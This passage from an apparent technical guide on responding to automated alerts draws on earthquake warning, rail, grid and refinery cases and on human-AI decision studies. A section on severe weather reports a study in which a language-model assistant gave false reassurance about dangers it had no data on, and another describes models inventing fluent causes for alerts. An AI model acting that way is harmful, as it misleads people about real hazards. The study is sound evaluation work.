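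5. **Log the grounds before the outcome is known.** Record the alert, its past precision, each check and its result, anything nobody could check, and the reason for the action. A reviewer can then judge the decision by what the operator knew, and the company has something to give a person with a legal right to an explanation.

6. **Escalate if the alert is still unresolved.** Hand it to someone with more authority or technical knowledge if the checks conflict, or if the only suitable action is one the operator may not take. Say what the checks have ruled out, and agree on what will happen if no answer arrives by the latest decision time.

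### When nothing confirms the alert

Lack of confirmation makes a burst less likely only if somebody looked and would probably have found evidence of one. If the water company has no crew available to check, the chance of a burst is still 17%. The operator should neither dismiss the alert as unconfirmed nor assume that it must be based on strong evidence. The operator should do whatever the company has decided a 17% chance justifies, perhaps lowering the pressure and looking again in half an hour.

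If an alert concerns something happening now, a lack of other reports can become stronger evidence of a false alarm as time passes. A burst pipe under a busy street usually brings phone calls from the public, so an hour without calls is much stronger evidence against a burst at 9 a.m. than at 3 a.m. If the alert forecasts a later event, however, a clean check today may be almost no evidence against it, since a manhole with no smoke this morning can still catch fire in November.

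A thorough search that finds nothing should usually end the investigation. Suppose a tip gives a 10% chance that a car contains contraband, and a full search would find it 95% of the time. After an empty search, the chance is about 0.6%. The original tip can't justify holding the driver any longer, because it is already factored into the 0.6%.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most experiments have found that an explanation mainly makes people more willing to follow the system, rather than better at telling good alerts from bad ones.

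Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test, either alone or with advice from software. They chose questions on which the software was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When the software also highlighted the words behind its answer, people were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different.

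On the beer reviews and logic questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explaining the software's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the software less there because its mistakes were easy to see. An operator who already knows what a healthy pump sounds like may also find a monitoring system's mistakes easy to see.

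Bansal and colleagues point out that in the many earlier studies reporting that explanations helped, the software was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the software alone 87% and the two together 75%. In such studies, an explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the software more often would have seemed to improve their judgment.

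Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, letting people decide usually gave worse results than the AI alone.

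This gives some support to acting on alerts from a system with a proven record, since people who know less than the system seem to be poor at choosing when to overrule it. However, most of these experiments used tasks such as classifying images or text, where wrong answers don't outnumber right ones. In monitoring systems, false alarms often outnumber correct alerts.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, but explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This could be because explanations make people more likely to follow a system that is better than they are. The comparison is exploratory, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, while the researchers made only small checks.

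Other recent experiments are closer to the older pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation, although they had become more confident. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

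In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × 4.7 points) − (share that is wrong × 2.3 points)

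If 80% of the advice is right, explanations raise accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points. For the burst-main alert, which is right 17% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points, or raise it by 0.8 points if the fall in overriding was only chance. Either way, explanations of this kind would be of little help to someone who receives mostly false alarms.

The results from Bansal and colleagues weaken the assumption that people who can see a system's reasons will catch its mistakes, though *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong. The results don't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, because Bansal and colleagues tested explanations added to an opaque model or written by an expert, and Rudin doesn't trust added explanations either.

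### What operators ask for and what they can do without

The security analysts surveyed by Rastogi and colleagues most wanted confidence scores and information linking an alert to a known attacker or method. They also wanted to know which inputs had contributed to the alert, what had happened in similar cases and which steps to take next. They preferred charts to long text. These requests are sensible, and several match the operator's sequence above. But the survey is weak evidence of how common they are, because some of the 236 responses were AI-generated and the researchers don't report how many remained after they removed those.

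People also like explanations that don't help them. In Bansal and colleagues' beer review task, 70% of participants found the AI's assistance useful when it came with expert-written explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

Short alerts can work well if people already know what the alerts leave out. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing described some of the problems to come. One voice assistant named problems in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. The other shortened an alert when the briefing had probably supplied the missing part. For example, it might say "battery low" without saying which drone. It used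 the time saved for problems that the listener didn't expect.

People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, and those with the first caught 78.5%. They responded correctly to 95.3% of the second assistant's shortened alerts and 97.9% of its full ones, and were about half a second faster with the shortened ones. The two assistants also alerted people to different problems and at different times, so the experiment doesn't show that shorter alerts caused the improvement. The second assistant's advantage was clear only when the briefing had covered few of the problems. People with the first assistant heard nothing about many of the later problems.

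Listeners could fill in the detail missing from those alerts or find it on the screen. An operator can't do the same for a missing cause unless training or the alert log has already covered the usual causes.

An alert may not need to recommend an action either. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players. In some games, software showed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only flagged that the moment was critical. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit from the flag alone. Players did worse in the moves that followed when they had been given the best move, and better when they had only received a flag. Weaker players benefited less from the flag alone, so new operators may need suggested steps that experienced ones don't.

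### Explanations that don't match the cause

Many explanations come from a second model built to imitate the first. Rudin argues that such an explanation can't be completely accurate, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even a close imitation may use different inputs. For example, the second model could imitate a score based on age and criminal history by using race, which is correlated with both in the data Rudin has studied. The explanation would then wrongly give race as the reason for the score.

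An image can mislead in the same way. Rudin shows two maps of the areas a program focused on in a picture, one for the label "husky" and one for "flute", and they are almost identical. Highlighting the crisp packet would likewise have shown the officers at Kenwood High School where the software detected a gun, but not what made the packet look like one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' understanding of a system and the accuracy of their joint decisions. That may be true, but the experiments above suggest testing it for each system.

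Language models make the problem harder to notice because they can write a fluent reason for almost any alert. If a model receives only the message "high temperature, pump 4", it may give a worn bearing as the reason, but this is a guess based on what often causes high temperatures in pumps. To report the actual cause of the alert, it would need the readings and the rule or calculation that triggered it, and even then it might describe them wrongly.

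Staff can test a language model's explanations of alerts on old alerts whose triggers they know. They can also change the input that an explanation names as the cause and run the alerting software again. If the explanation attributes the alert to temperature but the alert remains when the temperature is set to normal, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Staff can also give the model a false alarm caused by a broken sensor and check whether it reports a pump fault that doesn't exist.

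A well-written explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer to the logic questions, including the wrong ones. Participants who saw only the argument for the software's choice did worse when that choice was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar effect with explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

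### False reassurance about severe weather

A language model can also reassure people about a danger it has no information on. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested an assistant that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to advise people on preparing for bad weather. He saved 69 cases in which the US National Weather Service had an active alert and replayed them with and without the alert data.

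| What the assistant received | False reassurance |
|---|---|
| Current conditions but no official alerts | 26 of 69 answers |
| The same, with an instruction to disclose that it couldn't see alerts | 31 of 69 |
| Current conditions and official alerts, with the same basic instructions | 0 of 69 |
| Official alerts and the product's full instructions | 0 of 66 |

The answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but none explicitly denied that there was an alert. Only 12 answers disclosed the gap as instructed. The difference between 26 and 31 could be chance.

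Even with official data, the assistant with basic instructions still reported some level of danger 28 of the 32 times when no alert was in force, although it rated 27 of those as minor. Adding one sentence, which told it to state plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, cut the 28 false reports to 10. With the full instructions, there were no false reports.

This was a small test of one model over a few days in October, with no tornado or hurricane warnings. Fadurudeen built the assistant, judged all the answers himself, and chose the final categories after seeing early results. Zero out of 69 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. But the gap between 26 and 0 is large, and the basic instructions were the same in both cases.

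The test also showed that the assistant's software had no filter for test messages, a fault that the first step of the operator's sequence should catch. An early version of the data included ten tsunami warnings, all of them test messages.

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish between "no alert found" and "alerts not checked". Control room operators need the same distinction. If an operator asks a language model whether anything else is wrong at a pumping station, "no other faults" is evidence only if the model has checked the station's current readings. The model should therefore list which sensors it checked and when.

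## Acting when there is little or no time

Checking sensors, looking up past alerts and sending someone to investigate take minutes or longer. If an alert may arrive only seconds before the event, an organisation has to decide in advance what a person or a machine should do.

### The time budget

A time budget breaks usable time into its parts:

usable time = lead time − transmission time − decision time − action time

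In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (2025), Marcou, Lux and colleagues ran recordings of the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through EPIC, one of the programs behind ShakeAlert, the warning system for the American West Coast. They also simulated the delay in sending alerts to phones.

In the simulation of the first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, an alert reached a site in Antakya 25 seconds before the waves that usually bring strong shaking. Gaziantep, which is closer to the epicenter, had about five seconds. People need a median of nine seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. The table assumes three seconds for a person to decide and two for a machine to close a gas valve.

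| | Person in Antakya | Person in Gaziantep | Gas valve in Gaziantep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left when the alert arrives | 25 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decision | 3 s | 3 s | 0 s |
| Action | 9 s | 9 s | 2 s |
| Usable time | 13 s | −7 s | 3 s |

The person in Antakya can take cover with time to spare. In Gaziantep, only the machine can finish in time, although a person might still move away from a window. Three seconds is optimistic for someone asleep, as most people were when this earthquake struck. Half of people take longer than the median nine seconds, so a planner should use a longer time, such as one within which nine in ten people finish a drill.

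### Why an earlier alert usually costs more false alarms

The *prognostic horizon* is how long before a failure the forecast becomes accurate enough to use. Suppose software estimates that a pump has 45 days left when it has 30, 24 when it has 20, and 11 when it has 10. A planner who can tolerate an error of two days has a usable forecast only 10 days before the failure, while one who can tolerate five days has it 20 days before. If a spare part takes 15 days to arrive, only the second planner can order it in time.

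An operator can get an earlier alert by lowering the threshold, but early signs of trouble are weak and look more like normal variation. Suppose a sound pump's vibration varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres a second. A failing bearing adds 0.5 three weeks before the failure and 1.5 one week before. To catch half the failing pumps a week ahead, the operator sets the threshold 1.5 above average, and about 0.13% of readings from sound pumps exceed it. Catching half of them three weeks ahead requires a threshold only 0.5 above average, which about 16% of readings from sound pumps exceed. The extra two weeks therefore cost more than 100 times as many false alarms. (These figures are invented and assume that the variation follows a bell curve.)

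A better sensor, or one closer to the source, can give an earlier alert without this drawback. In the Turkish simulation, EPIC issued its first alert 4.6 seconds after the start of the first earthquake, which had many recording stations nearby. For the second, where stations were sparser, it took 10.4 seconds.

### First waves and the zone with no warning

An earthquake sends out P-waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second, and S-waves, which travel at about 3.5 and usually bring the strong shaking. Stations near where the earthquake starts detect the P-waves. Software then estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and sends an alert, which travels much faster than either type of wave. EPIC waits until at least four stations have detected the earthquake.

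The S-waves spread during that wait, so the people in most danger often get the least warning. An alert that reaches phones ten seconds after the earthquake begins is too late for anyone within about 35 kilometres of its starting point. Marcou and colleagues estimate that this late-alert zone had a radius of only 15 to 20 kilometres in the first Turkish earthquake. In the second, about 30% of the alerts to people who experienced severe shaking arrived after the S-waves.

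### Why a rupture's growth limits the warning

A large earthquake starts as slip at one point on a fault and grows as the slip spreads, which takes more than a minute in the biggest ruptures. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning a perfect system could give if nobody can tell at the start how far a rupture will spread.

Some researchers had argued that the first few seconds of P-waves are enough to determine an earthquake's final magnitude. Minson and colleagues cite an analysis of earthquakes between magnitude 4 and 8 in which small and large ruptures began the same way. They also note that Japan's official magnitude estimates rose as its recent large earthquakes grew. In their own calculation, they generously assume that the system can determine a rupture's final size when it is halfway through, and they ignore all delays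 in processing and sending alerts.

Even so, warnings of strong shaking come too late in many places. To warn someone 65 kilometres away of shaking at 10% of the acceleration of gravity, the system has to wait about 18 seconds to tell that a magnitude 8 earthquake is developing. S-waves cover that distance in about 19 seconds, so the person gets at most about a second of warning.

Minson and colleagues also simulated a favourable case for San Francisco, a magnitude 8 rupture that starts far up the coast and spreads towards the city. The table shows how much warning residents would get if the system alerted them at different levels of expected shaking.

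| Expected shaking that triggers the alert | Rupture's magnitude at that moment | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of gravity (light) | 7.0 | 48 s |
| 5% | 7.4 | 33 s |
| 10% | 7.6 | 19 s |
| 20% (very strong) | 7.7 | 8 s |

A rupture that has reached magnitude 7.0 may stop there. Earthquakes generally become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, so about five reach 7.0 for every one that reaches 7.7. If that ratio holds on this fault, roughly four in five of the earliest alerts, which give the extra 40 seconds, would be for ruptures that stop before very strong shaking in the city becomes likely.

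An earthquake warning system that knew the magnitude and location accurately would still make errors, because shaking at a given place can easily be half or twice the forecast. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) found that correct alerts would not be the most common outcome even for such a system, and that missed alerts would be more common than false ones. They therefore favour alerting people even when the expected shaking is far too weak to cause damage, which produces many false alerts but few misses. By the cost-loss rule, this strategy suits someone who only has to crouch under a desk better than a factory that has to halt production.

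A low threshold also makes up for errors in the estimated magnitude. EPIC's magnitude estimate for the first Turkish earthquake never exceeded 6.7, yet in the simulation practically everyone who experienced very strong shaking received an alert with a threshold of level 3 or 4 (weak or light shaking) on the Modified Mercalli scale. With a threshold of level 5, the system missed 52% of the people who experienced level 7 shaking and sent no alerts to Antakya, where the shaking exceeded level 9.

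### ShakeAlert's record

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that ShakeAlert registered 95 events large enough for a public alert between October 2019 and September 2023, and that 94 of them were real earthquakes. The system located several of these earthquakes inaccurately, mostly at the edges of its network, and produced no result for four others that were large enough for an alert.

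That 99% measures how well ShakeAlert recognises earthquakes, not how often its alerts come before dangerous shaking. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 41 public alerts over the same period, all for earthquakes that caused light shaking and little damage. It also reports that alerts sent through the government's wireless emergency system often arrived after the shaking had started.

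In December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* that ShakeAlert's first estimate took 15 seconds and put the magnitude at 5.6. About five million alerts went to phones. The longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, so people could have taken cover in some places but not in others.

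On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. A letter to USGS from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025) says notifications reached people hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. Software misread data from five stations as an earthquake. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres had produced false readings at three of the stations. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise.

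Requiring several stations to agree protects against false alerts only if the stations fail independently. Three of these stations shared a communications fault, so their agreement provided little more evidence than one station's reading. An engineer who connects machinery to any alerting system should check which failures could affect several sensors at once.

### Android phones in Türkiye

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use the motion sensors in ordinary phones. A stationary phone reports possible P-waves to a server, which compares reports from many phones (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). The system then sends a quiet "BeAware" notice for light shaking. For stronger shaking, it sends a "TakeAction" alert that takes over the screen and sounds an alarm.

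The system was running during the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, which killed more than 55,000 people. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, but it was actually 7.8. The system sent only 469 TakeAction alerts. About half a million people received the quieter notice, which would not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. For the second large earthquake that day, 8,158 phones received the TakeAction alert.

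Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again. In the simulation, the new version sent TakeAction alerts to 10 million phones, with up to 35 seconds of warning. But the researchers made the changes after studying this earthquake, so the simulation isn't an independent test.

Stogaitis reports that the typical error in the system's first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. But most earthquakes are small, so a low typical error doesn't rule out another error of about three for a very large earthquake.

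The system did much better in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, report that it detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. They report that it had 99% precision and caught 90% of true cases. The median warning for weak shaking was 56 seconds, but people near the source had less time. All of these researchers evaluated a system that they or their colleagues had built.

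### Three detectors before East Palestine

A train's wheel bearing usually gives more warning than an earthquake, but the railway's rules at East Palestine used up nearly all of it. The digest of the official investigation, the NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*, gives the times and positions of the last three detectors. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

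| Detector | Time | Miles since previous detector | Bearing above air temperature | Who received an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:37 p.m. | – | 38°F | Nobody |
| Salem | 8:13 p.m. | 10.8 | 103°F | Help desk in Atlanta |
| East Palestine | 8:52 p.m. | 19.2 | 253°F | Train crew |

A sound bearing usually runs 20 to 25°F above the air temperature, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024). According to Press Herald's *Crew tried to stop Ohio train after alert about overheating wheel bearing* (2023), the railway required crews to stop and inspect a car if a bearing was 170°F above the air temperature, or at least 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle. That other bearing measured 20°F above the air temperature at both Sebring and East Palestine. If it was also about 20°F above at Salem, the difference there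 was 83°F, so neither rule required a stop.

A surveillance camera at Salem photographed the bearing on fire about 40 minutes before the derailment. The detector measured the outside of the bearing, where the NTSB says heat from inside can take 30 to 60 minutes to show. Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024) reports that investigators concluded the crew could have stopped in time if somebody had told them about the fire.

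The only analyst on duty at the help desk was dealing with higher-priority alerts and didn't notice the one from Salem. He told investigators that if he had noticed it, he would have followed the rules and watched for readings from later detectors. The next detector was at East Palestine. A second analyst might have spotted the alert, but would have had no instruction to stop the train.

The alarm reached the crew less than two minutes before the derailment. The engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal, so even an instant decision to brake could have saved very little time.

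### A rule based on the trend

Between Sebring and Salem, the reading rose by 65°F in 36 minutes, or about 1.8°F a minute. Projecting that rise to the train's arrival at the next detector gives:

103 + (39 × 1.8) ≈ 173°F

A rule that stopped trains when the projected reading exceeded 170°F would therefore have stopped this one near Salem, with about 40 minutes to spare. But the projection would have been just below the limit if the railway had expected the train to reach East Palestine two minutes earlier. A simpler rule that stopped trains whenever a bearing warmed by more than 50°F between detectors would have stopped this one by a margin of 15°F.

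It is easy to choose 50°F after seeing the readings. The harder question is how many trains with sound bearings would also stop. This train had 149 freight cars, and a typical car has eight bearings, for a total of about 1,190. With 30 comparisons per bearing on a long journey, the railway would apply the rule nearly 36,000 times. If a sound bearing broke it once in a million comparisons, the rule would cause one needless stop every 28 journeys. At once in 100,000, it would cause about one every three journeys. (Both rates are invented, but the railway could find the real one by running the rule on old readings from all its trains.)

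The railway could also use the trend to trigger a less drastic response, such as slowing the train while someone checks the latest camera image. At Salem, the image would have been enough to decide what to do. Such a rule would still miss some failures, because a bearing can go from below the alarm temperature to seized in less than a minute.

### The Iberian blackout

In the blackout of 28 April 2025, operators in Spain and Portugal had about half an hour to deal with early signs of trouble and almost no time at the end. An expert panel's final report, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors rather than a single cause, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid falls in generators' output and generator disconnections. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports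 that the panel called the system's inability to control excessive voltage a "key" factor.

Power flows and voltages swung back and forth twice that day, from about 12:03 to 12:07 p.m. and again from 12:19 to 12:21. Operators calmed the swings, partly by reducing Spain's exports to France and connecting more lines. But these steps also made high voltage more likely, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

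The first generators on the Iberian grid disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Most of it happened in the last half-minute. A rapid series of losses began just before 12:33, the lines to France disconnected about 25 seconds later, and the grid collapsed within a few more seconds.

Generators disconnect automatically when high voltage could damage them. But many also hold the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of alternating-current power that affects voltage but delivers no useful energy. When one of these disconnects, the voltage can rise further and cause others to disconnect. Cutting off customers, the usual automatic response to a shortage of generation, can raise the voltage even more because it leaves the lines even more lightly loaded.

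Grid operators could have decided long before that day how much voltage-control equipment to keep running, how high a voltage a generator must withstand before disconnecting, and what to do if calming a swing raises the voltage. During the half-hour of swings, people still had time to choose between measures and watch for side effects. In the last half-minute, nobody could have known which generator would disconnect next, or telephoned power stations to keep them running. Only automatic controls already in place could have helped, and only if they were strong enough to stop the voltage rising.

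### Preparing the action beforehand

An organisation can save decision time by authorising a particular person to take a particular action without asking anyone. At East Palestine, a rule allowing the analyst to stop a train after a 50°F rise would have let him act on the Salem alert. The authorisation should name the trigger, the action and a deputy, and should protect anyone who follows it from blame for a false alarm.

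If a person might be too slow, a machine can act unless somebody cancels:

time available to cancel = lead time − transmission time − machine's action time

Suppose a flood alert is issued 30 seconds before the water arrives, the alert takes two seconds to reach the operator, and the gate it triggers takes eight seconds to close. The operator has 20 seconds to cancel before the gate has to start closing. That is enough time to check a camera for workers under the gate, but not to find out whether the flood is real, so the instructions should list the few valid reasons for cancelling. The cancellation also has to reach everyone who is responding, which apparently didn't happen at Kenwood High School.

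Designers also have to choose a *safe default state*, which the equipment enters if it loses power or contact with the alerting system. For example, a railway signal that fails usually turns red. The system should still record the loss of contact rather than report an emergency, because operators need to know which happened.

Drills show whether the time budget is realistic. Staff should run them at night and with the usual number of people on duty, and time each step. A drill that sent the Salem reading to the help desk would have shown that, under the rules, no one would act before the train reached the next detector, 19 miles away.

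### When a machine should act alone

Automatic action makes sense if the loss and disruption it causes are small compared with the harm it might prevent, if people can easily reverse it, and if someone has tested what happens when a false alert triggers it. Slowing a train before an earthquake usually meets these conditions. Minson and colleagues note that the operator can resume service if the shaking doesn't come. In USGS's *Earthquake early warning*, Meier adds steps people can take with little disruption, such as putting down saws and dangerous chemicals or backing away from warehouse racks.

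Reversing an action can be much slower than taking it. A machine can close a building's gas valve in seconds, but a technician may have to visit before anyone can safely turn the gas back on. One technician can probably cope if 100 valves close by mistake at different times over a year, but if a false alert like the one in Nevada closes all 100 at once, some buildings may be without heating for days. A test of one valve would not reveal this problem.

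Stopping can also be more dangerous than carrying on. A burning train should usually leave a tunnel before it stops, a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash behind it, and a hospital ventilator has to keep running. In Spain, disconnecting generators protected them but endangered the grid.

When there is little or no time to act, the designer has to compare the risk of stopping a train or car automatically with the risk of ignoring the alert. If an unexpected stop causes a serious crash one time in 500, and ignoring the alert causes an equally serious one one time in 1,000, an automatic stop doubles the danger. Slowing down, moving to a safer place or switching to a backup may reduce both risks. If the right choice depends on where the train or car is, the software needs that information before it acts.

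### When it is too late to prevent the event

An alert can still reduce harm after the event has begun. In the Turkish simulation, the Antakya site had 25 seconds before the S-waves arrived but 64 seconds before the strongest shaking. Someone who woke only when the shaking started might still have had time to take cover.

During a blackout, an automatic alert can start a hospital's generators and send lifts to the nearest floor while they still have power. It can also warn crews to prepare for a long repair. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, so having fuel and staff in the right places would matter more than saving a few minutes at the start.

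At East Palestine, the final, critical alarm came too late to save the train, but it could have helped the firefighters. They reached the fire at about 9 p.m. and at 9:04 asked the railway for a list of what each car was carrying. The railway didn't provide it until shortly before 10. If the alarm had automatically sent that list to the local emergency services, they could have had it before the first fire engine arrived.

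## Keeping operators and the public responsive to alerts

The analyst at the railway's help desk missed the Salem alert because he was dealing with other alerts. Even an accurate, early alert achieves nothing if the person who receives it doesn't respond. People may start ignoring alerts after many false ones. If the system is usually right, they may instead stop watching the equipment themselves and miss a problem that the system doesn't flag. An organisation needs to know which problem it has because lowering the alert threshold, for example, catches more events but also produces more false alarms.

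### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* means acting when the system gives an alert, and *reliance* means relaxing or turning to other work when it is silent. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) studied both in simulated drone missions. Participants navigated and searched for targets while an automatic alarm monitored the aircraft's gauges. If the alarm often went off when nothing was wrong, they responded to it more slowly. If it often missed faults, they spent more time checking the gauges and did worse on their other tasks.

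The two effects aren't fully separate. In a follow-up experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, perhaps because people who distrust a system's alarms also distrust it when it's silent.

| What people have experienced | When the system gives an alert | When the system is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms | They respond slowly or not at all | They may check the readings themselves |
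| Many misses | They usually still respond | They check the readings, and other work suffers |
| Very few errors | They respond quickly, sometimes without checking | They stop watching, so a rare miss goes unnoticed |

The last row describes *over-reliance*. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that over-reliance is most likely when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

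Over-reliance can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a system catches 90% of faults, and an operator who keeps watching catches 60% of the rest, for a total of 96%. If a new version catches 95% and the operator stops watching, the total falls to 95%. (These figures are invented.)

Ignoring some alerts also costs more than people may realise. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants in their experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are real, checking one costs $100, and missing a real event costs $5,000. Checking every alert costs $100,000. Checking a random 10% costs $10,000 but misses about 90 real events, for a total of $460,000. If alerts all look alike, checking either all of them or none is cheapest, and the cost-loss rule determines which.

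### False alarms and tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that false alarms endanger the public. It compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after accounting for differences such as tornado strength and time of day, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

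In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such pattern in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' estimates of the ratio didn't match the actual figure, and residents generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. When participants were also given the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

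These results may be more compatible than they look. Suppose that only people who don't take shelter are hurt, and that 90% of people take shelter in one area but 88% do in another with more false alarms. In the second area, 12% of people are unsheltered instead of 10%, so casualties are 20% higher. That increase is within the range Simmons and Sutter found for deaths, yet a survey of 1,000 people in each area could easily miss a difference of two percentage points in sheltering.

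Poor visibility may also explain the casualty figures. Where hills or trees make tornadoes hard to see, forecasters may issue more false warnings and residents may be less able to spot the danger themselves. Residents may also not count every official false alarm as one. If a tornado passes through the next town, they may remember the warning as a close call.

A modest reduction in false alarms therefore probably won't change public behaviour much, though even a small change could save lives. This evidence is less informative about control rooms, where one operator can receive more alerts in a shift than a household receives in years.

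### The flood of alarms at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Milford Haven refinery. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control valve on a vessel's outlet was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in until the vessel filled, then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which wasn't designed for liquid. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

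HSE's guidance sheet *Better alarm handling* reports that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. At just 30 seconds per alarm, two people would have needed over an hour to deal with them all. That workload is enough to explain why operators would miss an important alarm, even if they neither distrusted the alarms nor relied on them too much.

Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion. HSE also blames the faulty valve reading, attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, and screens that gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have been more useful than many of the alarms.

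### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Staff who ran an oil pipeline through Marshall, Michigan, had such a comparison but misread it. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reports that the line burst at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. Within about five minutes, the leak-detection system also showed a large imbalance between the oil entering and leaving the line.

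An analyst attributed this alarm to *column separation*, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full. The alarm then cleared, and nobody discussed it again during that shift. These alarms clear after a shutdown because the oil stops flowing, so the clearing was not evidence that the pipe was sound.

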